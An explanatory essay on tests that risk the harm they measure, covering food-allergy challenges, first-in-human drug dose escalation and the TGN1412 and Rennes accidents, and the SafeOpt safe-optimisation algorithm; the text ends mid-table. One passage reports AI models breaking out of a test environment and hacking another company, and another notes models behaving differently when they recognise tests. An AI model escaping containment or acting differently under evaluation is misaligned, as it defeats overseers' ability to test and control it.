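# When Learning About a Danger Means Taking a Risk: Cases and Rules for Exploration

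## Why some safety questions cannot be answered without risk

Safety testing checks whether something can cause harm before people rely on it. Usually the tester can do this without putting anyone at risk. An engineer can find out how much load a beam will bear by loading it in a press until it buckles, and only the beam is lost. Some questions have no such safe test. Doctors learn how much of a new drug a person can tolerate by giving it to people, and companies that build AI models learn how well a model can break into computers by letting it try. Such a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, so whoever runs it has to decide how much risk to accept to get the answer.

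Testing a child for peanut allergy is a familiar example. A doctor can prick the skin with a little of the allergen or measure antibodies in the blood, but *Eliciting Dose and Safety Outcomes From a Large Dataset* reports that these tests have a high false-positive rate in children. To settle the question, the child has to eat peanut. *Emerging diagnostic and therapeutic opportunities in food allergy* describes this procedure, the oral food challenge, as the last step when other tests have given no definite diagnosis. The clinician feeds the child increasing amounts at fixed intervals and stops when symptoms appear or the child reaches a preset maximum dose.

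*The shift towards lower-risk oral food challenges* (Sage, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of 590 oral food challenges at BC Children's Hospital in Vancouver from 2019 to 2021. The result was positive in 155 challenges (26.3%). The child needed epinephrine, the emergency drug for severe allergic reactions, in 49 challenges (8.3%), and three children went to intensive care. The other 435 challenges were negative, a result that no skin or blood test could have given with the same confidence.

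A food challenge is a form of exploration, which means taking an action partly or wholly to learn what it does. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five practical research problems. One was safe exploration, or how a learning machine can try things out without making a disastrous mistake. They also asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. The book and the skin prick are both proxy tests, which are safer tests whose results people take as evidence about a more dangerous situation.

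Containment means using barriers to keep a test's effects from spreading outside it. An allergic reaction stays in one child's body, so the clinic needs only staff who can recognise and treat it. Viruses and computer programs can escape a test. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*).

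A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for ending a test or series of tests. The food challenge ends at the first symptoms or the maximum dose. Stopping limits further harm but does not repair harm already done. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* illustrates this with the buckled beam, which stays buckled after the engineer switches off the press. Harm is irreversible when no later action can undo it.

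A test can also do damage through its result. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A laboratory that makes such a pathogen runs two risks, since the organism may escape and the published sequence may reach someone who wants to use it. Withholding the sequence does nothing to contain the organism. The problem of exploration concerns only the risk of running the test, which would remain even if nobody published the result.

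### What a dangerous test is worth

The benefit to weigh against the danger is the value of information, which is how much better one expects to decide after learning something than before. That value is zero if no possible result would change the decision. Doctors apply the same standard, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says tests are useful only if the result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

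Suppose a company has built a system that brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, and that the chance of its being unsafe is 5%. Leaving the system on the shelf is worth 0. Deploying it untested is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

so without a test the company deploys. Now give the company a perfect test that costs nothing and harms nobody. It deploys the system if the test finds it safe, holds it back otherwise, and can expect 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The test is worth the difference, which is 5. All of that comes from the one case in twenty in which the test prevents a loss of 100.

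Now suppose the test itself can cause an accident, with a loss of 1,000, and that the chance of this is the same whether or not the system is safe. The expected loss from testing is then 1,000 times that chance, and the test is worthwhile only when the chance is below 0.5%.

If the chance of an accident is 0.5%, testing causes an average loss of 5, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the system already seemed to be unsafe. If that likelihood is below 5%, the test prevents less loss on average than it causes. If it is above 50%, the system is so unlikely to prove safe that the company does better to hold it back without testing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar threshold model in medicine, in which doctors neither test for nor treat a very improbable disease, treat a very probable one without testing, and test only when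 the probability is in between.

Often, though, a test goes wrong only because the system is unsafe. If an unsafe system causes an accident in a fraction q of its tests, and a safe one never does, the expected loss from testing is 0.05 × q × 1,000 = 50q. The test is then worth running if q is below 10%. This allows the same overall accident rate as the 0.5% limit, because 10% of 5% is 0.5%, but all the risk now comes from the 5% of systems that are unsafe.

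So most of the risk of testing falls in the cases where the answer matters most. In the Vancouver figures, for example, all 49 challenges that required epinephrine were among the 155 positive ones. The rate was therefore 32% for positive challenges and zero for the other 435, and the average of 8.3% describes neither group. For the same reason, a tester can run many tests without incident and learn nothing about q if every system tested happened to be safe.

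The risk of testing also makes people reluctant to test where they most suspect danger. After 2019 the Vancouver clinic began to send many children with convincing skin or blood results straight to oral immunotherapy, which feeds the patient small, regular doses of the allergen. The share of food challenges that required epinephrine fell from 15.0% in 2014–2017 to 8.3%. Sage and colleagues presume that this was partly because many of the children most likely to react were no longer being challenged. They also concede that some of the treated children may never have had the allergy, since no challenge had confirmed it.

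In the calculation, too, a stronger suspicion that a system is unsafe can be a reason not to test it. The table uses the same gains and losses, and only unsafe systems can cause accidents in it.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Best choice without a test | Worth of a perfect, harmless test | The test pays if an unsafe system causes an accident in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | deploy (worth 8.9) | 1 | 10% of tests |
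| 5% | deploy (worth 4.5) | 5 | 10% of tests |
| 20% | hold back (worth 0) | 8 | 4% of tests |
| 50% | hold back (worth 0) | 5 | 1% of tests |

As long as the company would otherwise deploy, the limit stays at 10%, because the test saves 100 in the same cases in which it risks 1,000. Once the chance of an unsafe system passes about 9%, the company would hold the system back anyway. A test is then useful only if it shows that a suspect system is safe after all, and that benefit justifies less danger as the chance of an unsafe system rises.

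These limits are generous because they assume a perfect test. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Richard de Neufville presents the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of any information. If the company's test missed half of all unsafe systems, it would be worth 2.5 instead of 5, and the tolerable accident rate for an unsafe system would drop from 10% to 5%. The limits also assume that a loss of 1,000 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* links this way of measuring to risk-neutral settings, but a company is unlikely to be risk-neutral if the larger loss would ruin it.

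A deeper difficulty is getting the numbers. If an accident costs a million, the limit on q falls to one in 10,000. To establish so low a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 accident-free tests of unsafe systems, which nobody will run. Van de Poel (2015) met the same obstacle in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* when adapting the ethics of medical experiments to new technology. Codes for medical research require that benefits outweigh risks. For new technology, van de Poel required only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, because weighing the two properly requires knowledge of the risks that is usually lacking.

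### Six questions about a danger

A tester without trustworthy numbers can still ask what kind of danger is involved. Van de Poel's framework has sixteen conditions, including that the experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn, that they can stop, and that they scale up in deliberate steps. Whether a tester can meet such conditions depends largely on the answers to six questions.

1. Does the danger give a graded warning? A graded warning is a measurable sign that grows as danger nears, as when a mild rash comes before trouble with breathing. Of the 106 positive challenges in Vancouver that did not require epinephrine, 78 ended at the mildest grade of reaction. The opposite is a no-warning threshold, a limit whose position is unknown and which gives no sign until someone crosses it. Small steps help against the first kind of danger. Against a no-warning threshold they may only postpone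 the crossing.

2. Does the result arrive before the next step? The interval between doses in a food challenge gives a reaction time to show. If it took a month to appear, a clinician who raised the dose every half hour would be ignoring a warning that was on its way.

3. Can the harm be undone? A mistake that someone can repair costs a known amount and teaches something for next time. After irreversible harm there may be no next time, at least for the person harmed. Van de Poel asks experimenters to avoid such harm where they can and to compensate for it where they cannot, though compensation presupposes that someone is left to receive it.

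4. Is there a safe starting point? Careful exploration begins inside a safe set, meaning the settings that the evidence so far supports as safe to try, and widens it from there. The evidence may put the starting point too high. In the data behind *Eliciting Dose and Safety Outcomes From a Large Dataset*, the dose expected to set off a reaction in half of allergic patients was below 30 milligrams of protein for every allergen, and the paper suggests adding lower steps to the challenge.

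5. Does a proxy test carry over? People who walk on frozen lakes measure the ice first, and Minnesota DNR (2026), the state's natural resources department, advises them to keep off anything under four inches. It also warns that ice a foot thick in one place may be an inch or two thick a few feet away, and that a foot of old, half-thawed ice may fail where four inches of new ice would hold. The measurement is accurate and the walker can still fall in. AI has its own version of the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answers about what it would do in an imagined situation are poor evidence of what it does once it has tools and can act, though they call the evidence preliminary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave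 differently in them.

6. Who bears the harm? The child who eats the peanut runs the risk and also gets the answer, and the parents can refuse. An explosion at a chemical plant harms neighbours whom nobody asked. Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can work for collective risks of this sort. Experimenters can hardly identify everyone whom the technology might affect, and if they could, each of those people would hold a veto, however large the benefit to the rest.

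## Raising the dose in the first human trials of a drug

In a first-in-human trial, nobody has taken the drug, so the evidence about a safe dose comes from animals, cells and similar drugs, whereas a clinician who feeds a child peanut knows how thousands of other people have reacted to it. Researchers start with a dose that looks far too small to do harm and raise it in steps, giving each dose to a small group. Each step slightly widens the range of doses considered safe. Computer scientists have also described this process mathematically.

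### The first dose and the first volunteers

Toxicologists look for the highest dose that causes no harmful effect in animals, called the "no observed adverse effect level" or NOAEL. They convert it into a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* for first human trials accepts the NOAEL as a benchmark. It advises the companies that commission trials to base the conversion on the amount of drug that reaches the body, because the same dose can produce very different levels in an animal and a person.

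Sponsors can also start from the "minimal anticipated biological effect level" (MABEL), the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. They estimate it partly from tests on human cells. For healthy volunteers, EMA expects a first dose below the one that produces the drug's intended effect, unless the sponsor can justify a higher one. The safety factor should allow for how new the drug is, how steeply its effects rise with dose, how long they last and how well the animals represent people.

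In a typical group of eight volunteers, six take the drug and two take a placebo. In staggered dosing, one or two "sentinel" volunteers go first, and the others follow only after a waiting period. The sponsor and the trial doctors review the results before moving to the next dose. Usually the first groups take a single dose and later groups take the drug daily.

Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from the trial, so there is little reason to take them near a toxic dose. Patients with advanced cancer may benefit, and many cancer drugs work only at doses that also do harm. Trials in these patients often aim to find the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose at which the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) stays within a chosen limit, often 25% to 33%. A DLT is a side effect bad enough to rule out a higher dose.

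### The 3+3 design

The traditional way to find that dose is the 3+3 design, which works as follows.

1. Treat three patients at the current dose and watch them for a fixed period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none of them has a DLT, move up to the next dose with three new patients.
3. If one of them has a DLT, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of these three has a DLT, and stop otherwise.
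4. If two or three of the first three have a DLT, stop.
5. After stopping, take the next lower dose as the maximum tolerated dose. Many trials first make sure that six patients have had it, with no more than one DLT.

Let p be the chance that a patient has a DLT at the current dose. The trial moves up if the first three patients are all unharmed, or if exactly one has a DLT and the next three do not. The chance of moving up is therefore

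(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

For p = 30% this gives 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494.

| Chance of a DLT at the current dose | Chance that the trial moves up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

So a trial that reaches a dose that seriously harms half of patients still moves to a higher dose about one time in six. Three patients are too few to rule out even a high rate of harm. If the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity were 63%, all three would still avoid it about one time in twenty.

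Many trials also stop too early because of the same small numbers of patients. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies* reports 10,000 simulated trials of four doses with true DLT rates of 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The correct choice was the 30% dose, but in the 3+3 trials the first dose was selected 50.3% of the time. The formula gives a 50.6% chance (1 − 0.494) that a trial stops at the second dose, which is close to the simulated result. It also predicts that about 15% of trials (0.494 × 0.309) would treat patients at the 60% dose.

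### Using the results from every dose

A 3+3 trial decides each step from the three or six patients at the current dose and ignores everyone treated before them. The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the results so far to estimate the risk at every dose, including doses that nobody has taken. The investigators begin with a guess sᵢ at the DLT rate for each dose i, and a common version of the model then sets the true rate at

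pᵢ = sᵢ^β.

If β is 1, the guesses were right. A smaller β means that the drug is more toxic than they thought, and a larger β means that it is less toxic. The investigators give each value of β a starting probability f(β). If yᵢ of the nᵢ patients at dose i have had a DLT, the updated probability is

f(β | data) ∝ f(β) × ∏ pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(nᵢ − yᵢ).

The next patients get the dose whose expected DLT rate is closest to the target θ. In practice, most trials start near the lowest dose and do not skip doses.

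Suppose that β can take only three values, all equally likely at the start, and that the target is 30%. The DLT rates would be:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More toxic than guessed (β = ½) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| As guessed (β = 1) | 1% | 4% | 16% | 36% |
| Less toxic than guessed (β = 2) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 13% |

Three patients take dose 1 and three take dose 2, all without harm. Then one of three patients has a DLT at dose 3. The probabilities of the three rows become 31%, 55% and 14%. The expected DLT rate is now 22% at dose 3 and 40% at dose 4. Since 22% is slightly closer to the target, the next patients also get dose 3.

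This calculation treats a rate ten points too high as no worse than one ten points too low. Escalation with overdose control uses the same kind of model but limits the chance of an overdose. The next patients get the highest dose for which

P(pᵢ > θ | data) ≤ α,

where investigators often set α at 25%. In the example, dose 3 is too toxic if the first row of the table is true, which has a probability of 31%. That is above the limit, so the next patients get dose 2.

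The methods can also disagree after good news. If three more patients took dose 3 without harm, a 3+3 trial would move up to dose 4. So would a CRM trial, because the expected rate at dose 4 would have fallen to 33%. Overdose control would not allow it, since there would still be a 75% chance that dose 4 was too toxic.

In simulations, CRM usually finds the right dose more often than 3+3. In the four-dose example from *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, it did so in 62.2% of trials, against 34.6% for 3+3. But CRM trials also settled on too high a dose more often, in 26.9% of trials against 15.2%. In a simulation in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, CRM also used fewer patients. When the true maximum tolerated dose was 150 mg per square metre of body surface, 3+3 trials put it at 125 on average and used 19.4 patients, while CRM trials put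 it at 141 and used 15.5, with slightly fewer DLTs.

James, Symeonides and colleagues found similar results with real data when they reanalysed a cancer trial using six different sets of starting guesses. With every set, CRM would have put fewer patients on doses that were too weak or too toxic. They describe this reanalysis in a later paper, *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (2021).

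The starting guesses matter more when there are few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three doses and found no benefit from CRM. The 3+3 trials found the right dose 45.7% of the time, while the CRM trials found it between 36.1% and 49.3% of the time, depending on the guesses and the group size. With one set of guesses, CRM's success rate ranged from 9.7% to 81.2%, depending on how toxic the drug was.

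### London, 2006

The best-known failure of a first-in-human trial happened at the first dose, so better statistics would not have prevented it. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody designed to activate immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The trial began at Northwick Park Hospital in London on 13 March 2006. The same day, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*, all six volunteers who received the drug had life-threatening reactions, while the two on placebo did not. The Royal Statistical Society (2007) described the consequences as long-term in some cases.

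BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reported that the British regulator found the trial had followed its protocol and used the correct dose, with no sign of contamination. The plan was dangerous even though the staff carried it out correctly.

The first dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, which the sponsor had derived from the NOAEL. Jennifer Sims, in a presentation on EMA's website, started instead from the dose at which the antibody would occupy 10% of its receptors, and arrived at about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose that the volunteers received. A simple model of binding shows how much this matters. If C is the drug's concentration and K the concentration that fills half the receptors, the occupied share is

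C / (C + K).

At 10% occupancy, C is K/9. Multiplying the dose by 100 raises C to about 11 times K and occupancy to 92%. The British government's expert group calculated 86% to 91% for the actual dose. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported measurements of roughly 45% to 80%, still many times the 10% that Sims used.

The animal tests had suggested a wide margin of safety. The expert group concluded that the drug's intended action had set off a flood of immune signals, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The group also warned that a drug designed for a human target may act more weakly in other species. A high NOAEL for such a drug may only mean that the drug barely works in the animal.

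The trial staff dosed the whole group at short intervals, without waiting to see how the first volunteer fared, and six people had bad reactions. Since the reactions came on the same day, waiting a day after dosing the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five.

The expert group recommended that sponsors of higher-risk drugs use more kinds of evidence to set the first dose and treat volunteers one after another, as PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* describes. In 2007 EMA issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials, which included the MABEL in choosing the starting dose for drugs it classed as high-risk.

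### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk. The Portuguese company Bial had developed it to block an enzyme called FAAH, mainly as a possible painkiller. About ten similar drugs had already entered development without causing brain damage. A French research company, Biotrial, ran the trial in Rennes. The first dose, 0.25 mg, was about a four-hundredth of the human equivalent of the NOAEL. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, and other groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days, all without serious harm.

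On 6 January 2016 six volunteers began taking 50 mg a day. On the evening of the fifth day one went into hospital. At 8 the next morning Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose, and it suspended the trial that afternoon. The volunteer who had gone into hospital first died. Four of the others developed neurological symptoms, and two of those four still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

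The *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire* (2016), by an expert committee that France's medicines agency (ANSM) set up, attributes the injuries to the drug and suggests that it probably built up in the brain and attached to something other than FAAH. Volunteers had tolerated single doses of 100 mg and a total of 200 mg over ten days, but the first to fall ill had taken a total of 250 mg in five days. The committee wrote that it was "as if something gave way" at a particular dose or concentration. For practical purposes this was a no-warning threshold, although two volunteers on 10 mg had had short spells of blurred vision, which the trial's monitors dismissed and which did not recur at higher doses.

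Even so, the trial had given reasons for caution. Animal data had suggested that blocking FAAH completely would take 10 to 40 mg. In the volunteers, 5 mg blocked it almost completely, so a higher dose could add little to the intended effect and mainly made the drug more likely to act elsewhere. Information from a 50 mg group therefore had little value, but Bial planned to go on to 100 mg.

The dose also increased by the largest factor when the risk was greatest. Earlier steps in the daily-dose groups had doubled the dose, but the step from 20 to 50 mg multiplied it by 2.5. From about 20 mg, the amount of drug in the blood was rising faster than the dose. Bial and Biotrial could not take this into account because they had blood results only from the 10 mg group when the 50 mg group started. ANSM's committee thought the larger step had probably contributed significantly to the accident.

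The stopping rule was also weak. The protocol required the trial to stop if four of the eight people in a group had severe reactions. Two of the eight were on placebo, so in practice this meant four of the six who took the drug. If a dose gave each person a 50% chance of a severe reaction, the rule would stop the trial only 34% of the time, compared with 83% under 3+3. The French government's inspection report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), adds that the protocol set no threshold for events that put someone in hospital and no rule for when to stop dosing within a group.

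The two French reports differ on whether Biotrial suspected the drug that night. Because Biotrial went on to give the sixth dose, the committee inferred that the company had not considered the drug a possible cause of the volunteer's illness. d'Autume and Duhamel state that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the volunteer went into hospital. Their account deserves more weight because they were assigned to investigate how the company had run the trial. They found three major failings: Biotrial gave the sixth dose without asking the hospital how the volunteer was, it did not tell the other volunteers or ask them to renew their consent, and Biotrial and Bial informed the authorities only three days later.

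Nobody knows whether leaving out the sixth dose would have protected the other five volunteers, who had already taken as much as the man who died. Staggered dosing might have protected them, but the daily-dose groups had no sentinels. Even a one-day gap might not have been enough, because the others would already have taken four doses when the sentinel fell ill on day five. To keep them from taking any, the sentinel would have had to start at least five days ahead.

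The inspectors concluded that the protocol had broken no rule. The 2007 guideline had said little about dose increases beyond advising sponsors to proceed with caution. ANSM's committee recommended staggering daily-dose groups, waiting for blood results from the dose immediately below, and raising the dose in smaller steps towards the end. EMA rewrote its guideline the following year. Sponsors must now justify their planned dose steps and maximum exposure, and explain how results from the trial will change them. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) says that the new text also covers criteria for stopping a study and the continuous review of safety data. That revision is still current, according to EMA's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials*.

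### Why step-by-step dosing usually works

Accidents like these are rare, and d'Autume and Duhamel judged from the published literature that the risk to people in first-in-human trials is extremely small. One reason is that most drugs cause milder effects before severe ones, such as headaches, dizziness or changes in the blood, so a trial that stops at moderate harm seldom reaches severe harm. All the dose-finding methods depend on these milder effects appearing first. In a 3+3 trial, three patients without a DLT are a reason to raise the dose, but if a drug causes severe harm above some threshold with no milder effects below it, three patients just below that threshold would also have no DLT.

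The warning must also come before the next dose. It came within a day in London and after five days in Rennes, and by then the staff in both trials had already dosed the other volunteers. Waiting longer between volunteers solves this if researchers know roughly how long a reaction takes to appear, but it makes the trial slower and more expensive.

The people at risk can also consent to the risk, and can change their minds as the evidence changes. That is why the inspectors treated Biotrial's silence on the morning of 11 January as a major failing in its own right. The volunteers had signed a form stating that they would be told of any new information that might affect their willingness to continue.

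Finally, a drug harms only those who take it. Ninety people received BIA 10-2474. By the time the committee reported, follow-up examinations had found no drug-related damage in anyone outside the 50 mg group.

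## Tuning a machine without leaving its safe range

Engineers who tune a machine face much the same problem as doctors who raise a dose. A drone's flight controller, for example, is a program that turns errors in position into steering commands, and numbers called gains determine how strongly it reacts. The drone may fly accurately or crash depending on its gains, but nobody can be sure which gains are good until the drone flies with them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for such cases. It searches for the best setting of an unknown system while testing only settings inside the current safe set. Most later work on the problem builds on SafeOpt.

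### What the user has to supply

SafeOpt chooses from a finite list of settings. Testing a setting x gives a slightly noisy measurement of its score f(x), and x is safe if f(x) is at least the safety threshold h. In the original version the score also measures performance, so the aim is to find the highest score without testing any setting that scores below h.

Besides the threshold, the user has to give the algorithm at least one safe setting to start from. This is often a sluggish setting that works badly but does no damage.

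SafeOpt predicts the scores of untested settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting an expected score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The model assumes that similar settings have similar scores. A function called the kernel determines how closely the scores of any two settings are related, and its length scale is the distance over which that relation fades. The confidence bounds on a score are

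l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x),

where a larger β gives wider, more cautious bounds.

Suppose that before any test every score has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One test then gives a score of 1.5. For a setting whose score has correlation ρ with the tested one, the model now gives

μ = 1.5ρ / 1.01 and σ² = 1 − ρ² / 1.01.

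| Correlation with the tested setting | Expected score | Standard deviation | Lower bound (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tested setting itself) | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.87 | −0.99 |

With a threshold of 0, the close neighbour looks safe and the distant one does not, although the model's predicted scores for both are well above 0. The close neighbour would not look safe either if β were 4, because its lower bound would then be −0.44.

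The last thing the user supplies is a Lipschitz constant L, which caps how fast the score can change from one setting to the next:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between the two settings. A danger that jumps at some point instead of changing smoothly has no such constant.

### How the algorithm widens the safe set

SafeOpt repeats five steps.

1. Certify settings. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.
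2. Find the safe settings that could widen the set. These are the settings that would certify at least one new neighbour if their true score were as high as u(x).
3. Find the safe settings that could be the best. These are the settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
4. Among the settings found in steps 2 and 3, test the one with the widest confidence bounds.
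5. Update the Gaussian process with the result and go back to step 1.

The user can stop once all the bounds in step 4 are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. The algorithm then recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound.

Step 2 matters because settings at the edge of the safe set usually have poor scores, so an algorithm that looks only for good scores tends not to test them. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound. They ran both on 100 random functions from 100 starting points each. The simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes failed to expand past a stretch of poor scores and settled on a local peak.

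In an example with a single gain, the safety threshold is 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The machine is running at setting 1.0, where the lower bound on its score is 0.8. The score cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 1.4. If it then tests 1.4 and finds a lower bound of 0.5, it can certify another 0.25, up to 1.65. If the lower bound at 1.65 turned out to be 0.2, the next step would be only 0.1. The steps shrink as the margin does, whereas in the Rennes drug trial the largest proportional increase in the daily dose came just before the accident.

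All of this depends on the constant. If the true value is 4, the first step should have stopped at 1.2. The score at 1.4 could be as low as 0.8 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.8, as far below the threshold as the starting point was above it. The measurement at 1.0 would be the same with either constant, so it couldn't show which one was right.

Setting the constant L too high is safe but can halt the search. If L is 4 and the settings on the list are 0.25 apart, the user can certify only settings within 0.2 of the starting point, so even the nearest one is too far away.

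### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually recommends a setting whose score is within ε of the best reachable score. The user chooses δ, the tolerated chance of failure. The guarantee holds if the starting settings are safe, L is correct, the noise is bounded, and β is large enough for the bounds to contain the true score at every setting throughout the search.

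A setting is "reachable" if a chain of certified steps leads to it from the starting set. Suppose the settings between 2.0 and 2.4 are unsafe and the best setting is at 3.0. A test certifies every setting within a certain distance, so a test at 1.9 that certified 2.5 would also certify the unsafe settings in between, which cannot happen if L is correct. SafeOpt therefore never reaches 3.0, however many tests it runs, unless someone supplies a second safe starting point above 2.4.

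An early trial of SafeOpt used data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats, with 126 electrode configurations. The score was the muscle activity each configuration produced. Poor configurations can be painful and set back recovery. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while an ordinary optimisation algorithm soon chose configurations below the safety threshold.

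### Thirty flights with a drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways while overhead cameras tracked it. The score penalised position errors, abrupt movement and strong steering commands.

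The list contained 10,000 combinations of the two gains, including some that were certain to cause a crash. The researchers started from a stable but poor controller and set the threshold slightly below its performance, because a threshold equal to the starting score would have left no margin for certifying any neighbour. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant from the algorithm, counting a setting as safe whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold, and fixed β at 2.

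After 30 flights the algorithm had found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and no flight had scored below the threshold. The first three tests were close to the starting point, later ones were further apart, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. An ordinary optimisation algorithm would have begun with the combination of gains the model was least certain about, and that combination makes the drone unstable.

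In the next experiments, reported in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), the team tuned a more sophisticated controller and at first judged safety by how closely the drone followed its target position. Very aggressive settings scored well on that measure, but they also amplified measurement noise, and the team abandoned the run after a serious crash. The certification rule had worked correctly, but the score it was applied to was a poor measure of danger.

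Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed this by measuring safety separately. They extended SafeOpt so that a setting must meet several safety limits, each modeled with its own Gaussian process, before the algorithm tests it. They limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second, because rapid rotation is a sign that the drone is oscillating around its target. With this limit, the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it reached the dangerous settings.

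They then had the drone fly a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second, and added a limit of 0.2 metres on the average tracking error. They raised the speed in stages, each time choosing the highest speed at which they could already certify some gains as safe using the model. They reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking a limit. At higher speeds, the drone would have strayed too far from the circle.

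The usual versions of SafeOpt have to check every combination of gains. With 100 values per gain, two gains make 10,000 combinations and five make ten billion. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) replaced this exhaustive check with a series of smaller optimisation problems. On an industrial positioning machine that works to less than a thousandth of a millimetre, their version cut computation to a seventh and tracked the target 30% better than an established safe-learning algorithm.

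### Bounds that users cannot know

The drone flights lacked the protection of the original proof because the researchers had simply chosen β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found the same shortcut in every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of. A value that does satisfy the proof is

β = ‖f‖ + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the noise, and γ is the most that the tests so far could have revealed about the function. The term ‖f‖ is the function's norm in a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", the family of functions that belongs to the chosen kernel. Roughly, it measures how large and bumpy the function is by the standards of that kernel. The other term is positive, so β must be larger than the norm. If the norm is 10, β must be above 10, but users typically choose 2, 3 or 4.

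To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 tests per run. With β fixed at 2, about 4% of runs included an unsafe test. The rate varied widely between functions, and on the worst one 2,862 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. When they used a valid formula for β and supplied the true norm, no run was unsafe.

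With a fixed β, the chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of tests. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed β roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, while the original guarantee covers the whole series. If the model is right, a setting whose lower bound lies exactly on the threshold at β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent tests of such settings would have about a 50% chance of including an unsafe one.

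The valid formula does not solve the problem, because the user has to supply a number for the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive an upper limit on it from what an engineer realistically knows about a machine. The user cannot find a limit by trial and error either, because SafeOpt is supposed to prevent those errors. Without a sense of the norm's scale, nobody can tell whether 10 or 1,000 would be a cautious guess.

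Their main repair is an algorithm called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It certifies x′ from a single measurement y at x if

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With L = 2, a threshold of 0 and errors of at most 0.1, a measured score of 0.9 at setting 1.0 means a true score of at least 0.8, which again certifies settings up to 1.4. If L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty and not just with high probability. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which of the certified settings to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but cannot cause an unsafe one. A related version, LoS-GP-UCB, works without a list of settings and can handle more of them at once.

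The simulations show what each approach costs.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
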